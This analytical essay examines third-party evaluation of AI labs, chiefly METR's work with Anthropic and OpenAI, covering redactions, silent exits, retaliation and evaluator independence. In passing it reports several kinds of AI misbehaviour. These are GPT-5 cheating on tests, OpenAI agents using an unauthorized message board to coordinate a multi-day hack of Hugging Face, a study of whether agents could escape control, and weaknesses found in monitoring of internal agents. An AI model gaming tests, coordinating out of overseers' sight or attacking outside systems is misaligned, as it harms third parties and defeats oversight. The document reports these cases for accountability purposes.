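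Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. The public report opens by stating that, except where noted, METR's conclusions did not depend on redacted information. METR says that companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it neither marked these removals nor qualified the opening statement to reflect them. Readers who trust that statement may therefore misjudge how much of the supporting evidence the public report includes.

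METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them explicitly that it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It made small edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or to add information.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. The improvement is smaller than it looks, since a lab that controls which facts may appear has little need to control the wording. It also did not extend to tests of new models. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's staff again had to approve the text.

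### What METR held back

METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and METR says this shaped the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit for this reason, and it also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. A careful editor might cut such a claim from any report. But the pressure may go one way, because a company will complain about weak claims that make it look bad, while nobody in the process has a reason to complain about flattering ones. Readers can't check how METR applied its test, because they don't know what it cut.

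METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This probably harmed the public more than the missing claims did, because a customer choosing a supplier, or a regulator deciding where to look first, wants to know which lab is worst. A finding about four companies together does each of them less harm than the same finding about one, so D falls and all four find it easier to stay. But B also falls for the most careful lab, because it gets no credit for its care.

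METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. It calls the exercise an excellent step towards a model of third-party assessment that others can repeat, and says that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. The main conclusion gives METR's position some support. METR found small rogue deployments plausible and expected them to become substantially harder to stop within months, so the terms did not prevent it from publishing an uncomfortable conclusion about the industry as a whole. It is much less clear whether they would have allowed one about a single named lab.

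A commenter on METR's summary argued that it described the structural limits of voluntary evaluation, since an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for early 2026. METR could not write about the industry without the labs' cooperation, while a lab that declined to take part would have lost little, because few people were asking which labs were missing.

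### The principles of October 2026

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic announced the team's employee-like access. Under the approach's transparency principle, METR may disclose that a company made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR applied the same principle in its November assessment of Anthropic.

This changes what readers can expect to learn about redactions more than it changes who decides what they learn. In the early 2026 exercise, METR could flag an important redaction, but it had set itself a high threshold for doing so and left smaller removals unmarked. The terms now provide for a plain statement that redaction took place. The table compares four arrangements, including the one Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo Research's announcement of its work at OpenAI.

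| Arrangement | What the lab can remove | What the evaluator tells readers, or may tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 (older terms) | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed no conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Any non-public information about the company | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
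| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Labs have nearly as much power to redact as before, but readers now know more about what is missing. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that this table and its remarks elsewhere covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to keep secret. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning where the evidence is redacted, but they can see which conclusions to take on trust.

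Apollo's terms at OpenAI limit the acceptable reasons for a redaction, while METR's statement of its principle does not. The limit is effective only if Apollo can tell when a stated reason is a pretext, which can be hard because information that embarrasses a company is often confidential too.

A right to disclose redactions does not help if a lab stops cooperating before there is anything to redact. Public announcements do help. Because the presence of METR's team at Anthropic is public, people would ask why if its reports stopped. OpenAI publicly named its four evaluators before most of their work began, which has the same effect.

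METR did something similar for labs that have not signed up to anything. Alongside its principles, it published concrete proposals for three assessments. The first covers a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The second covers whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third covers how much AI is speeding up the lab's research. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to an assessment of its monitoring based on the second proposal. Because the proposals are public, outsiders can at least ask each lab whether it has accepted, which makes them harder to refuse quietly than a private invitation.

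### What silent exits hide

An invented example shows how much silent exits can distort the public record. Evaluators begin assessing 100 labs and would find serious problems at 30 of them. Of those 30 labs, 20 leave silently. So do 7 of the other 70, perhaps because the work takes too much staff time or they worry about leaks.

| | Serious problems | No serious problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
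| Lab stays, evaluator publishes | 10 | 63 | 73 |
| Lab leaves silently | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| All assessments | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The public sees 73 reports, of which 10 (14%) show serious problems, but the true rate is 30%. Even if every published report is accurate and honest, a reader who takes them as a fair sample will think serious problems are less than half as common as they are.

If the exits were visible, readers would know which 27 labs had left. Twenty of them (74%) are problem cases, so leaving would be strong evidence that a lab was a problem case, even though the evaluator had published nothing about it.

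An evaluator could also publish the number of exits without the names. In this example, readers would then know that between 10 and 37 of the 100 labs had serious problems, a wide but accurate range. With only a few labs, the number alone would nearly identify the company that left, and METR's exercise had four known participants.

Labs would behave differently once their exits were visible. The seven with nothing serious to hide would look like problem cases if they left, so most would probably keep cooperating despite the staff time it takes. If five of them stayed, 20 of the 22 remaining exits, or 91%, would be problem cases. A lab with serious problems would then gain little by leaving, since nearly everyone would assume it had them.

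### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* worked out the general form of this argument in 1981. Each analysed a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it or keep quiet, but cannot lie. Suppose that quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume a quality of 50, so every seller above 50 would do better to prove it. Buyers would then assume a quality of 25 for the sellers still silent, so every seller above 25 would speak up. The same reasoning repeats at 12.5 and below, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking. Sellers reveal their quality without any law requiring it, because buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

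This argument depends on conditions that AI evaluation has mostly failed to meet. If it held for AI labs, evaluators would hardly need legal powers, because careful labs would invite them in and the public would infer that the others were less careful.

Buyers can treat silence as bad news only if they know that the seller has something to reveal. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that when some sellers really have no information, those with bad news can hide among them. A lab that leaves silently can hide in the same way among labs that were never evaluated. If the invented example included another 100 labs that no evaluator ever approached, 30 of them with serious problems, the public would see 127 labs without a report, of which 50, or 39%, would have serious problems. That is not much above the 30% for all labs, so the public could infer very little from a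 missing report. xAI, for instance, is not among the four participants in METR's exercise. The list alone doesn't show whether METR never asked it, whether it declined or whether it left, so a fair reader should infer nothing from its absence.

Buyers can be sure that silence means bad news only if disclosure itself also does the seller little harm. Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that when revealing information harms the seller, for example because competitors can use it, some sellers with fairly good news keep quiet too. Redaction takes evidence away from the reader, but it also takes away a lab's best excuse for leaving, since a lab that can strike out its trade secrets can less easily blame them for its exit.

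The argument also assumes that a careful lab can prove it is careful, and Cotra's article gives reasons to doubt this. Cotra writes that the science of loss-of-control risk is at best in its early stages, that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that labs may have trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks they report. Cotra therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. If a careful lab cannot offer proof, it cannot distinguish itself from a careless one, and the careless lab has nothing to fear from staying silent.

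The process also can't start unless the best seller gains by standing out. METR's decision not to invite comparisons removed much of that gain. The decision made sense as a way to keep four rival labs in one exercise, but it also meant that the safest lab got no more credit for taking part than the least safe.

Finally, people have to act on what they infer from a lab's withdrawal. If customers keep buying and governments ask no questions, a lab can withdraw openly and lose nothing. This had begun to change by the autumn of 2026, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had made public promises that journalists and rivals could hold them to.

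A lab that is afraid to quit an assessment can still narrow it. It can supply fewer records or drop a question, and the evaluator's published report will look complete to anyone who doesn't know the original plan. Tracking which labs quit would not reveal this. The public learned that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot because Apollo had kept the right to disclose it.

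## What happened when findings were unwelcome or sensitive?

Most of what the public knows about labs' reactions to unwelcome findings comes from METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither lab is known to have cut METR off after a finding it disliked. But the public has seen much less of the evidence in some cases than in others, and saw the least from the November 2026 assessment, for which METR had unusually deep access.

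### The first reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" sabotage risk. Anthropic meant the risk that a model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR broadly agreed on the level of risk but had doubts about parts of the argument. Anthropic had given METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what Anthropic would withhold from the public.

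This hardly tested the relationship, since the main finding was favourable. Early in 2026 Anthropic shared another unredacted report, on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to change the public text to resemble the second. When a lab revises a text during a review, people who read only the final version can't tell what the reviewer objected to, so METR published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences.

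The first sensitive case involving OpenAI was GPT-5, which METR tested before its release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to read the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions from METR, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

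Only OpenAI could supply those answers, and outsiders had no way to check them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's text, so readers learned only what OpenAI allowed about the sensitive material. The cheating was bad publicity for a flagship model, but it evidently did not stop OpenAI from working with METR, which tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November.

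### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR's first clearly unwelcome finding about Anthropic came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had general weaknesses, and METR noticed that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR also found that Anthropic had considered only fully automated research, although AI could speed up AI research substantially, and add to the danger, before it could do all of the work.

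METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's original report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic and a critic could therefore both cite METR truthfully, because it had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its case.

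METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A lab that only summarizes its evidence has nothing to redact, so the number of redactions in a report can be a poor guide to how much evidence readers can't see.

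Anthropic seems to have taken the criticism reasonably well. METR wrote a second review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more people, give them more fine-grained answer options and report measures that would give earlier warning. By 12 August, METR staff were working on a much deeper assessment of the company.

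### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's most embarrassing case of 2026 also led to an outside investigation. OpenAI agents had used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Its contributors were Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

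The investigators published an appendix on their methods but withheld their code and prompts. Cotra still thinks they got "pretty far" towards sharing the evidence, and that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as Cotra can. Readers can't verify that claim, but giving them enough evidence to do so is a demanding standard, and METR's report on Anthropic that November did not meet it.

OpenAI kept working with METR, and the embedded pilot they agreed on in November covers a subject close to the one METR had just investigated.

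### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

METR assessed AI research acceleration at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The work began a month before Amodei called for a slower pace, so the pledge of embedded evaluators cannot have been the original reason for it.

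*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered: measures of each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, forecasts for a future model, and interviews. The list does not include a chance to try the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that METR neither requested nor received that access and worked from records and interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

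METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks with gradable results. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives METR's estimates as multiples of the earlier rate.

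| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval makes the 1.9 look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption can move the estimate down to almost 1, which would mean no acceleration, or up to nearly 3. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

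METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first would mean that Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than it seems.

The internal scores were an important gain from access. The newer internal models made it much harder to believe that Anthropic had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and then gone back to its old pace. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that. The internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in a recent system card, to 1.9. METR could publish these scores, so in this case readers benefited directly from the evaluators' access.

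It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. It thought other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

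In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. Writing code 12 times faster doesn't make a company's models improve 12 times faster, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and many of their experiments fail.

The 80% is easy to misread. If the figure is AI's share of the extra speed, a company moving at 2.0 times its old rate would move at 1.2 times that rate without AI. AI would then make its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2.0 / 1.2 = 1.67). On METR's central numbers, the company would therefore be moving twice as fast as before, but less than twice as fast as it would without AI.

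### What Anthropic removed

METR could state its main conclusions freely but could not disclose most of its best evidence for them. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability a lab gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

These redactions weakened METR's conclusions about future progress more than its estimate of the current rate. Readers can see the benchmark scores behind the current rate and argue about how to analyse them. Mowshowitz writes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take the finding about bottlenecks almost entirely on trust. It is arguably the more important conclusion, because a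 lab that has doubled its pace and is about to hit a limit poses a different problem from one that will double it again.

METR said that readers of its study of what makes a lab faster had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It said that its conclusions about four labs earlier in the year, in a study of whether agents could escape control, mostly did not depend on redacted material. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because trade secrets are the main evidence about what makes a lab faster but only some of the material in a study of escape from control.

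Even so, some readers drew firm conclusions from the published part. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Anthropic meets that threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its share sale, days before METR's report came out, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

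### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic had already addressed speed in its August 2026 risk report, which had a public and a private version. METR read the private version for the review it published alongside its assessment. Anthropic said publicly that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported.

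According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate the factor implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

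Anthropic's public statement fairly reported its best guess, but it was misleading because readers who saw "not yet" would reasonably assume there was some distance to go. This mattered because METR found that the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The reason Anthropic later gave for its redactions can't justify this omission. Disclosing that the factor might be above two would have taught competitors nothing about how to build better models, but it could have led the public to ask three months earlier whether the company had reached its own threshold.

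### The request from Parliament

Anthropic had told METR that the redacted details could help its competitors go faster. Brinsa quotes a similar defence by Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 to request the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White described the material as "highly commercially sensitive" and useful to other developers, and acknowledged that withholding it "makes it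 hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic called this a trade-off it was still assessing. It also said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and thought it right for the committee to examine them.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

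Byrne's argument is stronger. In its letter, Anthropic explains why competitors should not see the material, but a committee that keeps it confidential would not show it to them. Anthropic could reply that committees leak, or that each additional person who learns its secrets makes them less safe, but it made neither argument in the letter. It had already let METR's staff see the evidence, so it evidently accepts some risk of disclosure when it chooses who sees the material.

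### Should evaluators publish the evidence?

In September, several weeks before METR's report, Cotra argued that evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, instead of trying to verify labs' vague claims. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects this to help in several ways. Labs could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to try them. They find it hard to share such details privately, for legal and social reasons, and their papers and system cards often leave out what an engineer would need. Outside scientists could help set safety standards. Cotra thinks they would balance safety and speed differently, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from faster progress. Published evidence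 would also let others judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised a related problem the day before Cotra's article. Labs had promised to let evaluators see their operations, but the evaluators' results still had to be made useful. METR's November assessment illustrates the difference between access and evidence. METR gained evidence from its access, while the public received less evidence and a verdict from people it had reason to think competent. That is worth having, but someone who doubts METR's competence or its independence from Anthropic can do little with it.

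Cotra's argument is stronger because much of the redacted material was ambiguous and METR's own team did not agree. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on judgement, which readers can't assess without seeing the material. If the material had clearly supported a factor of two, another competent evaluator would probably have reached the same answer, and readers would lose little by trusting METR.

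Anthropic's reply is still strong, because the first benefit Cotra describes can also do harm. Publishing details that let competitors copy a good monitoring system makes the industry safer. But if METR published which training methods had given Anthropic the most improvement, competitors could copy those too, and the report would speed up the progress it was meant to warn about. Evaluators therefore have much more reason to publish full details of safeguards than of what makes research faster. Cotra partly allows for this, accepting that evaluators will have to work around redactions that protect intellectual property.

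The reply is weaker for the broad figures. An overall estimate of algorithmic progress would show other labs how well Anthropic was doing, but not how to do the same. A lab that learned it was behind might still spend more to catch up, and one that learned some bottleneck was unlikely to limit progress might invest where it had hesitated. These effects are plausible but seem much smaller than the effect of revealing a method, and the published conclusion that Anthropic had doubled its pace must already have some of them.

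Outsiders also can't separate the public interest in not speeding up Anthropic's competitors from Anthropic's commercial interest in staying ahead of them, because both are reasons for the same redactions. Anthropic is candid enough to give both reasons in its letter, and its support for an industry-wide slowdown makes the first more believable than it would be from most labs.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. That seems right, since METR's conclusions with half the evidence are more useful than no conclusions. Whether a legislature should accept the redactions is a separate question. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which Congress could do without worrying about losing future access.

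### Has any lab retaliated?

Four findings that a lab might have disliked are old enough for the lab to have reacted, and in each case the lab kept working with METR. The findings came from METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic, its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the Hugging Face investigation, and an exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this when Bot Mutiny reported it.

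Four cases are too few to show how often labs retaliate against evaluators. If labs cut off an evaluator after one unwelcome finding in three, independently each time, the chance of cooperation continuing in all four cases would be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. That chance drops below 5% only if labs retaliate after more than 53% of unwelcome findings. The record is therefore some evidence that labs don't usually retaliate, but only weak evidence that they never do. The cases are also not really independent, since three come from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and they are no evidence of how Google, Meta or xAI would behave.

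All four findings also became public, so the list would not include a case where a lab left silently before publication.

The November assessment is weaker evidence than its prominence suggests. Only a month has passed, and Anthropic may not have minded METR's conclusion much, since it supported Amodei's case for a slowdown. The evidence behind it was commercially sensitive, but that would give a lab reason to redact a report rather than punish the evaluator. A better test would be a finding that contradicted what a lab was telling customers or governments about its safety.

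Labs have also refused particular requests without ending cooperation. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not reacting to a finding. But a lab knows roughly how it uses its computing power, and can anticipate an unwelcome answer before the evaluator does. In September, while METR was working on the assessment, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A lab might decline because of an earlier finding, a tight schedule or a disagreement over terms, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

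Self-censorship is even harder to detect, because the evidence would be sentences that an evaluator decided not to write. METR has said it left out some unflattering claims in its early 2026 exercise, and in November it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It criticised them anyway, and its May review was blunt. So METR will publish some unwelcome things, but it is unclear how many others it has softened or dropped. To find out, someone with no interest in future access would have to read the same evidence and write a separate account. Byrne's committee would come close if it obtained the unredacted report, although it would still see only what METR selected from the material Anthropic chose to provide.

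## Are evaluators independent if they take no money from labs?

METR charges labs no fee, so a lab cannot punish it for an unwelcome finding by withholding payment. But METR relies on labs for free use of their models, and some of its staff have friends at the labs or may want jobs there. It is also far smaller than the companies it assesses, so it needs help from them that a larger evaluator might not. Any of these could affect its findings.

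### Donations and free credits

METR relies mainly on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times what it had sought for its three main lines of work for the whole of 2026. Its named supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives public money from the UK AI Security Institute and from its contract with the European AI Office, which provides a small part of its income.

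METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule does not cover investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in the same round. Either may have sold his shares since, and a donor's shares are a much weaker influence than a client's fee, because the donor would have to care more about the shares than about the research. But readers can judge this only if they know about the shares. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence, for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The AI Evaluator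 Forum publishes the standard, and METR staff helped write it.

METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from labs, a gift with cash value because labs sell tokens. METR could probably manage without them when testing released models. Running the 228 tasks of its revised suite six times each takes 1,368 runs, so at an invented average of $100 a run, testing one model would cost about $137,000. METR can now afford that many times over, although longer tasks, or using AI systems to read large volumes of records, would cost more. But METR can't buy tokens for a model that is not on sale. A lab that wanted to put pressure on METR would therefore do more harm by withdrawing access to its unreleased models than by charging for the released ones.

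### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it has worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the fullest case against METR's independence, quotes a passage containing both disclosures.

The prospect of a job at a lab can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Bak-Coleman points out that one of the evaluators who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the employment question in the AEF-1 checklist, because the question covers only people who work for the lab or a direct competitor while they evaluate it. It leaves out people who have a job offer from the lab or left it last month. The team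 was small and divided on the main conclusion, so one person's judgement could have mattered a good deal.

METR says its conflict-of-interest policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them, and that was more than the checklist required. Readers who know about the talks can trust the report a little less, but the evaluator still has the same reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

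METR was less thorough in another case. In its report for autumn 2025, it welcomed a senior economist whose most recent job was at OpenAI. The economist is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others a few months later. According to Bak-Coleman, that report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the OpenAI job. Scientific journals usually ask authors about recent competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

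Evaluators could object that few people understand these systems and that many of those who do have worked at a lab. That is a good reason not to ban such people from evaluations, since a ban would leave METR with less expertise. But METR could still adopt a rule like that of *PNAS*, which only requires authors to declare their interests and would add a few lines to each report.

### About 35 people

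According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and its website lists at least 27 technical staff. Anthropic employs thousands. In the autumn of 2026, METR had six people at Anthropic and had agreed to an assessment at OpenAI, in addition to researching time horizons and testing new models.

A shortage of staff can make an evaluator less independent, because a small team can't read everything a lab gives it. It has to ask the lab's employees where to look, and it may follow their suggestions because it has no time to search elsewhere. It can use AI systems to do more of the reading, as METR did with GPT-5's chains of thought, but that takes a lot of tokens, many of which labs provide for free.

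Two years earlier METR had considered the labs' reluctance a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. Now that it has $71 million in commitments and access close to an employee's at Anthropic, its main constraint there may be a shortage of staff. METR reported strong interest from candidates in the spring of 2026 and hired researchers, operations staff and policy staff. But many of the best-qualified candidates work at the labs or could, for salaries a nonprofit will struggle to match. The faster METR grows, the more of its staff are likely to have worked at a company it assesses.

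### Gyges's case against METR

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example, Gyges published an argument that calling METR a check on Anthropic is misleading. Gyges's reasons are that METR has close ties to the company, too few people, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Some of this is on record and some is Gyges's inference.

| Subject | On record | Gyges's inference |
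|---|---|---|
| Social ties | METR disclosed them, along with the shared research centre | METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants |
| Staff | About 35 employees | Only a tiny fraction work directly on evaluations |
| Free tokens | METR accepts them and calls them significant | They are worth many millions of dollars |
| Donors | METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded | The money was probably meant for METR from the start |
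| Access | Anthropic grants it by choice and can end it | METR's staff know they can be removed if they "don't play nice" |
| Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors | Amodei made it | It was a lie intended to sabotage regulation |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main grantmaker for nonprofit work on AI, and its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR separated in 2023. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges acknowledges that METR appears to have mostly cut its direct tie with Coefficient, but the programme at RAND, a large American research organisation, then passed on some of Coefficient's money. Gyges suspects that the grant's terms left few plausible recipients besides METR, but admits to having no proof.

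Even if that suspicion is right, it is weaker evidence against METR's independence than it may seem. A funder that worries about AI risk would want to pay for METR's work whether or not it owned shares in Anthropic. The sum is about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026, so METR could now lose a grant of that size and keep operating.

The comparison with accountants is stronger. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges adds that the accountant's managers should have no such history with the company's managers either. Gyges names no METR evaluator with such a relationship to someone at Anthropic, but METR's disclosure is too general for readers to rule it out. METR could answer the criticism by paying an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, as Gyges suggests.

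Gyges says least about whether any of these ties has changed a finding. METR's blunt review of May 2026 and its criticism of Anthropic's redactions that November are hard to reconcile with a staff that only wants to please its friends. But METR has also admitted that good relations with companies shaped the Frontier Risk Report. The ties could have had a small effect on wording and emphasis that nobody outside METR would notice.

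METR has never claimed the role that Gyges says it can't fill, and had disclaimed it in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. METR says independent funding is crucial to its choice of research and helps it keep that research accurate. Gyges accuses METR of complicity for not correcting Amodei. This seems unfair, because METR had been correcting people on this point for more than two years, though it could have done so again in September.

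In its October announcement, Anthropic listed independence among the things evaluators need and specified that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A month earlier, it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" but make it easier to verify.

Much of the disagreement is over what "check" means. A bank supervisor can order a bank to stop doing something, but METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. If a check must have that power, Gyges is plainly right, and METR would not qualify even if its staff had no social ties to Anthropic. But a check can also be someone who finds out what a company is doing and tells the public, which METR has done within the limits Anthropic set. In that role, METR's social ties matter more than its lack of authority, because readers who can't see the redacted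 evidence have to trust the people who have seen it.

### When OpenAI paid for a benchmark

Epoch AI took money from OpenAI and was criticized, mainly because it had agreed not to disclose the funding. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems. The best models then solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper only around that time, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it.

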